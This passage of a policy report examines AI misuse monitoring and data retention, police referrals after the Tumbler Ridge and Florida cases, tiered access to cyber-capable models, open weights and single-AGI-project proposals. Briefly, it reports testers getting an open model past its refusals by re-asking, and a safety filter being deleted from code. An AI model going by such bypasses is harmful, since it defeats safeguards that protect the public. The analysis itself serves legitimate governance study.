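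Anthropic and OpenAI had moved closer together. In August, before Anthropic's announcement, the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia told the Chinese trade publication CBINEWS, in *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, whereas OpenAI wanted to receive the alert and leave the case to the customer. Under Anthropic's new system, the customer both receives the alert and investigates the case.

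| Design | Who can read the content | Who receives the alert | What it can detect | If the customer is the wrongdoer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider keeps the logs (Anthropic's 30-day rule) | The provider's software, and approved reviewers after a flag | The provider | Patterns across requests and accounts | Little fails, since the provider can read the evidence, cut off access and tell the police |
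| Nobody keeps logs (plain zero data retention) | The provider's software, while it handles the request | The provider | Misuse that shows in a single exchange | The provider misses the pattern and has no evidence afterwards |
| Customer keeps the logs under its own keys (Enterprise Frontier Safeguards and one version of Private Safety Processing) | The customer's staff and the provider's software | The customer; OpenAI also sees a category and severity | Patterns across the customer's requests | Anthropic's alert goes to the wrongdoer; OpenAI can act on its own signal but can't read the evidence |
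| Provider stores the logs, encrypted under the customer's keys (the other version of Private Safety Processing) | The customer's staff and the provider's software | The customer; OpenAI also sees a category and severity | Patterns across the customer's requests | The provider has the logs, but the wrongdoer has the key |

### When the customer is the attacker

At a large bank, the most likely wrongdoer is a thief with a stolen password, a rogue employee or an AI agent that has gone beyond its instructions. The bank wants to catch all of them, and its security staff know better than Anthropic does what normal work there looks like. For such a customer, holding its own logs is better than the 30-day rule in almost every way. The same kind of software looks for the same patterns, and fewer outsiders can read the results. But the bank has to pay for the storage and, as Help Net Security observes,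 provide staff to review the alerts.

The design fails badly if the customer is a front for an attacker, because alerts about the attack then go to the attacker. Safety in that case depends mostly on which customers the provider accepts. OpenAI approves customers for zero data retention individually, and Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* requires firms to apply so that Anthropic can confirm they are eligible. Filters on single requests would still block some of the attacker's work.

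OpenAI's documentation describes "Safety Retention", which lets the company withdraw zero data retention from a particular customer, for particular models, to investigate or prevent severe misuse. Staff may then read flagged conversations. OpenAI promises to notify the customer in writing beforehand, which is fair to innocent firms but also gives a customer that is misusing the models time to stop or move elsewhere.

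Separate logs may also hide connections between customers. If a group spread an attack over stolen accounts at five firms, each firm's logs would contain only part of the pattern. Software could connect the parts only if it kept some trace of them outside the firms' own clouds. OpenAI plans to discard the conversations after analysis but keep narrowly defined signals of abuse. Those signals might be enough to link the stolen accounts, but adding detail to them would make the system less private.

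It is also unclear how long the logs will be kept. The Stack reports that firms will store the data under their own retention policies, but according to DeepLearning.AI's analysis, the 30-day requirement continues. If firms could choose, those with the most sensitive work would presumably prefer short periods, which would make slow attacks harder to detect.

Anthropic's temporary arrangement fits poorly with its August argument that data retention is essential. Until the new system reaches them, eligible firms can use the Fable models for internal work with zero data retention. Anthropic's *Covered Models* extends the offer to Fable 5.2, which was added to the list on 9 November, and allows the company to withdraw the offer. Perhaps Anthropic judged that firms it had vetted posed little risk for a few months. If so, retention matters mainly for customers it has not vetted. Commercial pressure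 could also explain the change, since OpenAI had promised zero retention less than two weeks earlier.

### How software can read what staff cannot

Both companies emphasise that their employees don't need to see the content of conversations, but their software has to decrypt a conversation to judge it. DeepLearning.AI raises this objection to both schemes, and adds that neither company had explained how its software would read data that the company says it can't see.

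One possible answer is confidential computing, which lets a computer's owner run a program on data that the owner cannot inspect. It usually works like this:

1. A chip sets aside a sealed area of memory and encrypts it, so that the people who run the machine can't read what is inside.
2. The chip computes a fingerprint of the program in that area and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in.
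3. The customer's software compares this fingerprint with that of the program it expects, and sends the decryption key only if they match.
4. The program decrypts the data inside the sealed area and releases only its answer.

OpenAI is trying this for the stage when the model runs. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*, reports that a small group of customers began testing the feature on 25 November. According to the Chinese news report *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (凤凰网, 2026), Private Inference and Private Safety Processing are the two parts of one business offer, and Private Inference is in alpha and has no published price.

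Sealed hardware still requires a customer to trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever has examined the program. A matching fingerprint proves that the expected program ran, but a customer who has never seen the code doesn't know what that program searches for. The provider could add new subjects to the search in an ordinary software update, and the encryption would not prevent this function creep. In the abstract of a talk, Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on such systems, lists software updates, appeals and incidents among the unsolved challenges (Tetali, in *Improving Safety with Privacy*).

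Gogia thinks the architecture is entirely feasible and that the hard part is verifying it. When DeepLearning.AI compared the schemes, neither company had published an independent audit. OpenAI had promised a technical white paper for September, and its documentation now cites one. The documentation also lists Private Safety Processing as an option for customers who set up their own storage. Anthropic was still introducing its system in phases in November. A useful audit would check that staff can't open the logs. It would also examine which subjects the software flags, who can change the list and whether the company tells customers about changes.

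### Why consumers did not get the same bargain

Anthropic's new system is for businesses, and consumers stay under the older rules. OpenAI's scheme also leaves out the Free, Plus, Go and Pro versions of ChatGPT. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that zero data retention never applied to those versions. A lawyer who describes a client's illness through her firm's account may therefore have much better protection than the client who describes it through a personal account.

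Bargaining power is part of the explanation. Anthropic designed its system with more than 100 organisations, and its talks included every American bank that regulators class as systemically important worldwide. These firms could refuse to buy, and their regulators gave them a reason to, whereas the companies would barely notice losing a single subscriber. Consumers' chats are also useful to both companies, which may train on them unless the user objects. Both promise not to train on business data without permission.

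A better reason is that the security team that receives an alert at a bank usually doesn't include the suspect. A consumer who received alerts about his own account would learn only that the software had flagged him. Most consumers also have no cloud storage set up for the purpose, and the company hasn't vetted them.

This justifies withholding from consumers the version in which the customer investigates, but not all privacy protection. A provider could store their chats under keys that its staff do not hold and use software to flag dangerous ones. Somebody would still have to read the few chats that looked most dangerous, and an independent body could hold a second key for those cases and record each use. OpenAI may be considering something similar, since it has advertised for an engineer to build private inference and storage for ChatGPT and future consumer devices.

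Storing chat logs creates risks even when a company behaves well. In 2025, during a copyright suit by *The New York Times*, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve logs that it would normally have deleted, including some that users had erased. OpenAI said that the order did not affect customers with zero data retention, because it had never kept their data. Not having the logs protects users from such an order better than any promise about staff access.

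### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

Eight people, five of them students, died in the shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 but had not told the police. After the shooting, the company said the account had not met its threshold for a referral, which was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others.

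British Columbia and the local school board sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in California on 21 September. They allege that the company's reviewers identified a credible risk and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, that its leaders declined, and that OpenAI later supplied ChatGPT to the same person again. Sharma (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, counts this as the 38th case about the shooting in that court, after seven by families in April and thirty more on 2 September. Sharma discloses having used Claude, a competitor's model, for the research. No court has tested any of the allegations. When the province sued, OpenAI had not yet answered the substance of any of the cases, and it maintains that they should be heard in British Columbia.

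If the allegations about the reviewers are true, OpenAI could have acted without more surveillance. Its software had flagged the account, and people had read the conversations. The mistake would have been in the decision about whom to tell.

Nearly eight months passed between the ban and the shooting. A rule that requires an *imminent* danger could exclude someone who is planning an attack for the following year, even if reviewers apply it perfectly. Removing the word "imminent" would make the rule cover many more people, including some who are angry, unwell or writing fiction.

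Hindsight makes the decision look easier than it may have been. The lawsuits concern one account, whose owner went on to kill. A court or regulator judging OpenAI's threshold would need to know how many similar accounts the company banned in the same months and how many of their owners hurt anybody.

Outside investigators may have trouble finding out how an AI company handles threats. As part of an ongoing investigation, British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents. In October the company asked the province's Supreme Court to review that order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). OpenAI is entitled to contest an order it considers too broad, but outsiders can't assess its handling of threats without seeing its records.

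### The arrest in Florida

Anthropic made the opposite choice in September 2026. A woman in Florida allegedly told Claude on the 26th that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office, and wrote the next day that she had a new gun. Software flagged the messages, and a human review team read them and told the police. Deputies arrested her at home without incident. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that prosecutors filed a felony charge on 30 September and that, according to the sheriff, she later said she uses AI like a "diary".

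The arrest may have prevented a shooting, or it may have punished someone for venting to an AI model. Nothing made public so far shows which, and a conviction would not either, because the charge is making a threat and does not require a plan to carry it out. A successful warning is hard to distinguish from a false alarm because no attack follows in either case.

The charge may not fit Florida's statute, which applies to threats sent in a way that another person may see, because the woman was apparently writing to a machine. If a court finds that the chat qualifies because the company's staff could read it, monitoring will have helped turn a private remark into a crime. A prosecutor could cite Anthropic's published policies, which tell users that it may share their data with the police, but few people read such policies, and someone who thinks of a chatbot as a diary probably didn't expect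 anyone else to read what they wrote.

The sheriff's warning that users are never truly anonymous may deter some real threats. It may also discourage people from telling a chatbot about violent thoughts when the chatbot could have urged them to get help. A similar chilling effect seems to have followed Snowden's disclosures.

Anthropic's stated threshold for disclosure is broader than the one OpenAI gave after Tumbler Ridge. Its privacy policy, in force since 10 September, allows disclosure if the company believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to a person or property. The policy doesn't require the harm to be imminent. The alleged messages named a target and mentioned a weapon within two days, so they might well have met a stricter test too.

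### What a duty to warn would change

The first claim in the province's suit relies on *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, a 1976 California Supreme Court decision. A patient told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman, and later killed her. Nobody had warned her. The court held that a therapist who determines, or by professional standards should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. No court has yet applied this duty to an AI company.

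A therapist has training and knows the patient, whereas an AI company's reviewer reads a few messages by a stranger and may not be able to tell a threat from fiction. The reviewer's position is most like the therapist's when the reviewer has read an account's conversations and concluded that the danger is real, as the province alleges happened at OpenAI.

If the duty covers only what reviewers actually concluded, a company can reduce its liability by looking less, but if it covers everything a careful company would have found, the safest course is to search everybody's conversations. The province also alleges that OpenAI publicly undertook to detect and refer threats and then did so carelessly. If that claim succeeds, other companies may promise less.

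Damages also affect how readily a company reports people. Suppose a company expects to lose $100 million if it fails to report somebody who then attacks, and $10,000 if it reports somebody harmless. It saves money by reporting anyone whose chance of attacking is above about one in 10,000, so nearly all the people it reports near that cutoff will be harmless. If each wrongly reported person could recover $1 million for a careless report, the cutoff would rise to about one in 100. These sums are invented, but lawsuits that punish only failures to report will push companies to report too many people, particularly since mass screening already flags more innocent people than plotters.

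American law already requires AI companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material. When OpenAI's software flags an image as such material, the company keeps it for manual review, even if the customer has zero data retention. This duty is easier to apply than a duty to warn about violence, because possessing the image is a crime whatever the user intended. A sentence about violence is usually alarming only in context, and a company can't read that context if its customers hold the logs. If a bank employee typed the Florida messages into such a system, the provider could not pass them to the police unless the bank supplied them. A legislature that wanted a duty to warn would have to place it on the bank or weaken the privacy that the bank negotiated.

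A narrower duty to report would avoid the worst of this. It could apply when a trained reviewer concludes that a user has made a specific and credible threat against people, whether or not the attack seems imminent. The reviewer would record the reasons for reporting or not reporting, and a company that followed the procedure in good faith would be protected from lawsuits by either side. The duty would not require anyone to search more conversations. It would probably have required a report in the Tumbler Ridge case, if the province's account is right. It might also have required one in Florida, so police would still need a way to check on a person before making an arrest.

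Press reports only partly show how common referrals are. The technology site Tom's Hardware, which Constantin cites, called the Florida chat at least the third of its kind to reach the police since August. Journalists learn of such cases mostly through arrests, so their count leaves out people whom officers visited and cleared. Before legislators consider a duty to warn, they should ask each company how many accounts its software flags for violence, how many of those a person reviews, and how many it reports. Legislators should also ask the police how many of the reports were groundless.

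## Choosing who may use the most capable models

Monitoring can catch people who misuse a model they already have, but a developer can also decide who gets the model. Anthropic, OpenAI and the makers of freely downloadable models made very different choices about this in 2026.

### Five degrees of access

A developer can keep a model in-house, share it with selected partners, admit anyone who passes an identity check, or offer it to everyone but block dangerous topics. It can also publish the model's weights, the trained parameters that anyone can then download, run and modify.

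| Choice | Cyber and biological safety | Identity data needed | Who gains power |
|---|---|---|---|
| No release | Outsiders can't misuse the model unless they steal it, but defenders and medical researchers can't use it either | None | The developer, over everyone else |
| Selected partners | A few defenders or laboratories get a head start, and few people are in a position to misuse the model | Details of each organisation and its security | The developer over applicants, and partners over their competitors |
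| Verified users | Many defenders and biologists get in, perhaps with some impostors | Identity documents, employer and purpose | The developer, and any government that reviews applications, over professionals |
| Public access with blocked topics | Attackers have to get around the blocks, and honest specialists lose some help | None in principle | The developer, over what everyone may ask |
| Open weights | Attackers and defenders get the same tool, and nobody can withdraw it | None | Users, over the developer |

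Developers can combine limits on who may use a model with limits on the topics it will address. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. The public gets a version with some topics blocked, and vetted organisations get one with fewer blocks.

Keeping a model in-house leaves a lot of power with the developer, even if it seems like the safest choice. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company spent several weeks using its unreleased Claude Mythos Preview to look for software flaws. It found thousands that the software's developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic wanted the flaws repaired, but the list would also have been valuable to any intelligence agency.

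### Why limits on capability tend to be blunt

*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes a three-stage "Misuse Chain" in which somebody acquires the capabilities for an attack, uses them to cause harm, and society then responds. To counter AI-written scam emails, for example, a developer could stop its model from writing persuasive emails to strangers, an email provider could filter out the scams, or the police could arrest the sender. Restricting the model would also affect charities and salespeople, while arresting the sender would affect hardly anyone else.

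Measures against misuse usually hinder good uses too, a problem Anderljung and Hazell call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. Measures that come earlier in the chain tend to be less targeted. Their shorter companion piece, *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, therefore recommends later measures where possible. It gives three conditions that strengthen the case for limiting capabilities anyway: the potential harm is especially large, later measures would not be enough alone, and the developer can aim the limit at likely misusers.

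An invented example shows how much targeting matters. Suppose that 9,900 defenders testing their own systems and 100 criminals want a model to write working attacks on known software flaws. Blocking the topic stops all 10,000. An identity check that wrongly rejects 20% of the defenders and wrongly admits 5% of the criminals stops 1,980 defenders and 95 criminals. Compared with open access, the check is worthwhile if a criminal does more than about 21 times as much harm as a defender does good. Replacing the check with a full block would stop five more criminals but 7,920 more defenders, so it would be worthwhile only if that ratio were above 1,584.

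Few cybercriminals are likely to do that much harm, but somebody who released an engineered virus might. A full block is therefore easier to defend for the most dangerous parts of biology than for computer security. But the identity check reduces privacy, because all 10,000 people have to prove who they are. A developer usually has to know more about each user if it wants to restrict fewer of them.

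Early limits can be narrow without identity checks if they apply to something few people need. Anderljung and Hazell mention export controls connected to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which mainly restrict particular chemicals and do not restrict information about toxicity. DNA screening is narrow for a similar reason.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make Mythos Preview generally available. Instead, selected organisations would use it to find and fix flaws in important software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. The eleven launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised up to $100 million in free usage and donated $4 million to groups that secure open-source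 software.

By June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic then extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also got access.

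Anthropic chose organisations where a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to protect as many people as possible with few admissions. Small organisations also benefit when a partner repairs software that they use. But a regional hospital would not qualify, and Apple and Microsoft won't find a password that the hospital's staff left on an open server. The programme also gives a participating bank months of help that its competitors don't get.

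Anthropic acknowledged in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, while about 200 organisations had been offered them. At the launch, it had suggested that an independent body might eventually be best placed to run such work. That would be an improvement, because a company that decides who gets these defensive tools has to choose among its own customers, suppliers and rivals.

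### How large the jump was

A developer that calls its model too dangerous to release is also advertising it, so outsiders need to check its claims. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Britain's AI Security Institute reported a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. In June the research organisation Epoch AI reviewed all the public evidence it could find.

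Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates finding a flaw from exploiting it in a working attack. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

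The gain in finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But the partners were spending far more on the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. In curl, heavily audited software for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thinks the model's advantage in this work may mostly be that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws matter.

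This pattern supports a narrower limit than withholding the whole model. Attackers need exploits, while defenders can do much of their work by finding and repairing flaws. A developer could let everyone use the model to search their own code for flaws but restrict its use for writing exploits. Anthropic later adopted roughly this limit for its public models. It can still hinder defenders, because a working exploit helps them confirm that a flaw is real.

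By Epoch AI's estimate, leading models would have reached Mythos Preview's level around November 2026 if the earlier trend had continued, which also suggests how long the restriction could be useful.

### Fable 5 and the weaker model behind it

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check each exchange. If they detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy Fable 5's abilities into a competing model, an older model called Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Users are notified of the switch, which occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions in Anthropic's early data.

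A false alarm here harms the user much less than one that leads to a police visit, because an honest programmer still gets an answer from a capable model. Anthropic could therefore set the classifiers to catch many requests that were probably harmless. With this "safety margin", as Anthropic calls it, someone who gets slightly past the classifiers still reaches mostly harmless material.

The restrictions affected some users much more than the average. Most requests about biology and chemistry went to the weaker model, so a biologist might rarely have got an answer from Fable 5 about her own work. Anthropic restricted these requests partly because of a test on the outer shell of a virus that doctors use to deliver gene therapy. Its new models predicted how genetic changes would affect the shell better than specialised protein models did, although Anthropic hadn't trained them for the task.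 The same skill could help somebody design a dangerous virus. By late November, vetted life scientists could apply for a version with fewer blocks, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

Three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to withhold Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all foreign nationals, including those it employed. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality right away, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and the public regained access to Fable 5 the next day.

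Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got the model to identify several software flaws and show how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. The company had an interest in playing the report down. If its account is right, the order removed a widely used model without keeping anything from attackers that they couldn't get from other models. Anthropic also trained a stricter classifier, which blocks the researchers' technique in over 99% of cases but interrupts more harmless coding work.

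In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. The order also shows that a ban on foreign users can require identity checks on everyone, because a company can't tell who is foreign without checking its American users too. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls on users' nationality.

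### Verified access for defenders

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February, and a week after the Glasswing announcement it said it would expand the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), the company doubts that it is "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wants objective criteria and automated identity checks to replace case-by-case choices.

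People who pass get versions of OpenAI's models that refuse fewer security tasks. Those who provide further proof about themselves can request GPT-5.4-Cyber, which can analyse a finished program for weaknesses without its source code. OpenAI first offered that model only to vetted security companies, organisations and researchers, so its approach to the highest level of access was closer to Anthropic's than the principle suggests.

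Individuals in OpenAI's programme must show government identification. From 1 September they also need a hardware-backed passkey, a login credential tied to a physical device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Anyone who declines returns to ordinary access.

Anthropic moved in the same direction in October with its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), which has three tiers called Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access. Applicants describe their organisation and security work, and confirm that they meet security requirements. Individuals can get only the lowest tier. Anthropic and the US government jointly review new applicants for the highest tier, so a Brazilian power company could need US approval to use the best tools on its own network.

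Anthropic may also refuse an organisation because of where it operates or because someone could force it to hand over its access. The company takes more care with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These checks help prevent governments from using the models against their critics, but Anthropic publishes only general grounds for refusal and describes no way to appeal.

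Both programmes create sensitive records. For Anthropic's identity checks, the vendor Persona collects and holds the documents and selfies, and Anthropic sets how long Persona keeps them. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* reports that the policy in force from 8 July also covers templates of facial geometry. Anthropic also stores members' conversations by default. A list of people with access to unusually strong hacking tools would help a hostile intelligence service decide whom to bribe or hack.

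A better design might let defenders prove they are qualified without giving the developer their names. A professional body could check a defender's identity and issue a credential that proves only that the holder is qualified. The developer could still cancel a misused credential, and a court could ask the professional body for the holder's name.

Verified access also affects competition. In October Anthropic was not yet accepting applications from companies that wanted to sell security products built on these models. By late November its own scanning product, Claude Security, ran on Mythos 5.2. The difference may be justified, since a developer can supervise its own product more closely than someone else's. But competitors can't tell whether a developer is restricting access out of caution or self-interest, which is another argument for letting an independent body decide who gets access.

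### Open weights

None of these gatekeepers can control a model that people have already downloaded. A hospital that ran an open-weight model on its own computers would not have lost access to it when the US government issued its June order. It also wouldn't have to send patients' records to an AI company. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* adds that users can adapt such models to special tasks, and that some safety research, including AISI's own, depends on access to weights.

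The same independence protects attackers, because a developer can't monitor a downloaded model, cut off a dangerous user or repair a safeguard. Nor can it recall the copies if the release was a mistake. Removing or bypassing safeguards may take little skill. Users of an early version of the image generator Stable Diffusion could disable its safety filter by deleting a few lines of code. When the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

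Open models are also getting closer to the best closed ones. In July AISI found that the leading open models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. They were also cheaper to run. One long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's older Opus models, an estimated $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far.

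If that gap also held for Mythos Preview, open models would have matched it between August and November 2026. AISI warns that its results do not predict this, because Mythos Preview was an unusually large jump. A Lawfare article argues that "the genie is out of the bottle", since freely available models are already very useful for many offensive tasks. But the evaluation it cites found that the open model Kimi 2.5 was worse than its closed rivals at discovering and exploiting flaws, the skills that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview.

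The best evidence of harm so far comes from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which on 24 November reported a "marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI agents (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The NCSC attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell unauthorised access to models that run on a company's servers. Some attackers could therefore have bought access even if nobody had published any weights, so identity checks at AI companies remain useful against these attackers.

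The NCSC also found that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that their tools let them do nothing a typical attacker couldn't. The agents were faster, cheaper and more thorough than people. Good security practice could prevent nearly everything the agency had seen. On this evidence, open weights have made ordinary attacks more common but have not yet enabled a new kind.

This supports publishing weights when a model adds little to what people can already download. If a model adds a lot, its developer could first offer it on its own servers for several months, learn how people misuse it, and publish the weights once defenders have had time to prepare. The case for caution is stronger in biology. AISI tested only cyber skills, so its results don't show how far open models lag in designing viruses, and a developer who misjudged that lag could not withdraw the weights after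 publishing them.

### Restriction against resilience

Supporters of early restrictions argue that acting early can prevent harsher and more invasive restrictions later. While only three companies have a dangerous capability, a government can control it by regulating those companies. Once the model's weights are on 100,000 private computers, the government can enforce a ban only by searching those computers or watching what people download. It might also be acting just after an attack, when frightened voters would accept much harsher measures.

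The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue nearly the opposite in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They say that keeping AI out of the wrong hands requires increasingly harsh enforcement as AI gets cheaper to build, and that it concentrates the market in a few companies whose failures affect everyone who depends on them. They would rather invest in resilience, so that society can better prevent and absorb attacks wherever the attackers got their tools. For example, they would rely more on email filters than on model refusals to stop AI-written scams. *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, published on Schneier on Security, likewise predicts that AI companies' safeguards will fail in the long term as small open models spread.

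Both sides expect dangerous capabilities to become cheap. They disagree about whether an early limit reduces the need for later surveillance or only postpones it. A limit can reduce that need if defenders use the time it gives them to make the capability less dangerous. If they don't, the pressure for surveillance will return when the capability spreads, and by then the government will have a system of permits and identity checks that it can extend.

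The NCSC's findings support Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about ordinary cyberattacks. Attackers got their tools from places that Glasswing could not close off, and good security practice would have stopped nearly all of the attacks. But many organisations have ignored advice on good practice for years, so preventable attacks still succeed. The findings also cover only attacks the NCSC knows about. One of its senior officials expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences are not yet reliable.

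The evidence is also already becoming outdated. On 1 December the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, two AI models had just solved the hardest hacking test AISI has built, which contained no planted flaw. The NCSC now wants organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and install security updates within hours, but a small town council with one part-time technician would need help to do that.

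Glasswing gave defenders some of the time that the argument for early limits depends on. Partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws before the public could use a model of that class. In early November, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that the Linux kernel project alone had repaired over a thousand vulnerabilities in one month, and that officials had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Nobody can tell how many attacks an immediate public release would have caused, or how many flaws a larger group of defenders would have repaired.

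Anthropic says that the slow part is now checking, reporting and repairing software flaws. More access to a model that finds flaws will not solve this without people to repair them. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announces $35 million in free usage for groups that help open-source projects, some of it for automating repairs. Many of these projects depend on volunteers, who may need wages more than free usage.

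A short restriction makes sense for cybersecurity if it comes with a plan for repairs and expires on a set date unless the developer can justify an extension. Six months would roughly match the lead that Epoch AI and AISI measured, and a longer restriction would mostly keep the tools from honest users.

Limits on help with designing viruses need to last longer than limits on help with finding software flaws. Software companies can send a repair to millions of computers overnight, but vaccines take months to make and improving ventilation in public buildings takes years. Limiting help with virus design also excludes fewer honest users, because far fewer people need it than need to find flaws in their own software. A developer could keep this limit for years, provided that it regularly reviews the blocked topics and gives qualified biologists access without making them wait for the defences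 to be finished.

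## One AI project or several, and who monitors computing power

A developer's limits on who may use its model don't bind competitors, which may build equally capable models and guard them less carefully. Some people who fear loss of control would therefore let only one organisation develop the most advanced AI. Such a project would usually aim for artificial general intelligence (AGI). *An international project to develop AGI*, a proposal from the research nonprofit Forethought, defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can, including experts.

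### The case for a single project

Competing companies have a reason to hurry. A company that spends three months testing a model may lose customers and investors to a rival that spends one, so managers may each do less testing than they would all prefer. A single project would have no domestic rival.

A single project might also protect its models better against theft, which puts the weights beyond the developer's control, as publishing them does. It would have one set of security systems to defend, and a government that depended on it would probably lend its best experts.

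The authority to pause AI development may matter most. If AI systems take over most AI research, progress could become so fast that people have little time to notice and correct mistakes. Forethought argues that being able to pause during this period, even for a few months at a time, could be hugely valuable. If five companies are each about a month from the same advance, a pause by one won't delay it, because the other four will carry on. A single project with a year's lead over any rival could spend much of that year on safety.

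### Racing, theft and power

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examined this case in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They updated the paper in 2025 and describe it as a rough research note. They agree that centralising would reduce racing between Western companies, but perhaps not by much, because teams inside one project can also race each other and regulation could slow down several separate companies. Competition can also improve safety, since rivals scrutinise each other's systems and publish safety research to look responsible.

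Merging American AI projects into one could make the race with China more or less intense. A country with a long lead can slow down and still stay ahead, so speeding up American development might make the race less intense. In a hypothetical example, the United States would reach AGI in 24 months and China in 30, a lead of six months. Pooling American chips in one project might cut the American time to 20 months and extend the lead to ten. But if China responded by pooling its own chips and finished in 25 months, the lead would shrink to five. If bureaucracy in the merged project then delayed the United States by three months, the lead would fall to two.

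Even with a longer lead, the United States might not pause. A president who had presented the project to voters as the way to beat China would find it awkward to stop just short of the goal. China might also try to slow the United States down, for instance by blockading Taiwan.

The effect of centralising on theft is similarly uncertain. Some weak points, such as separate security systems, increase with the number of projects, but others, such as staff and buildings, increase with total size. A single project would also be a more valuable target, so spies might attack it earlier and harder. Hadshar and Davidson expect a single project's model weights to be harder to steal but can't tell whether theft would become less likely overall. They think centralising would do more to keep models from less capable thieves than from China, which has the resources and motive to keep trying.

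It is much clearer that a single project would concentrate power. It would have more resources than any one of several projects, and no rival with the expertise and incentive to expose its misconduct. It would not have to sell its best models to keep up with competitors, so everyone else might have only weaker AI. It would also be closer to the government, because a president can pay more attention to one project than to five.

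A law could limit this power, for example by requiring the project to share its models with private sellers and forbidding it to lobby politicians or invest in media companies. But while competing companies have to sell their products to survive, the project would share its models only as long as the people in charge upheld that legal duty. Hadshar and Davidson wrote that they had seen no convincing plan for stopping the project from ignoring its limits once it had enormous power.

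They tentatively conclude that centralising would do more harm than good, because it would very probably concentrate power and might not reduce the other dangers. They are more confident that nobody should be sure centralising would be good. They also think the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects.

Supporters of centralising sometimes argue that AI development will centralise anyway, because training will become too expensive for more than one project. Hadshar and Davidson reply that rising costs favour fewer projects, but not necessarily just one. If training AGI cost $100 billion and the market for it were worth $250 billion, two companies could split the market and both make a profit, but three could not.

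### When theft and AI takeover weigh more

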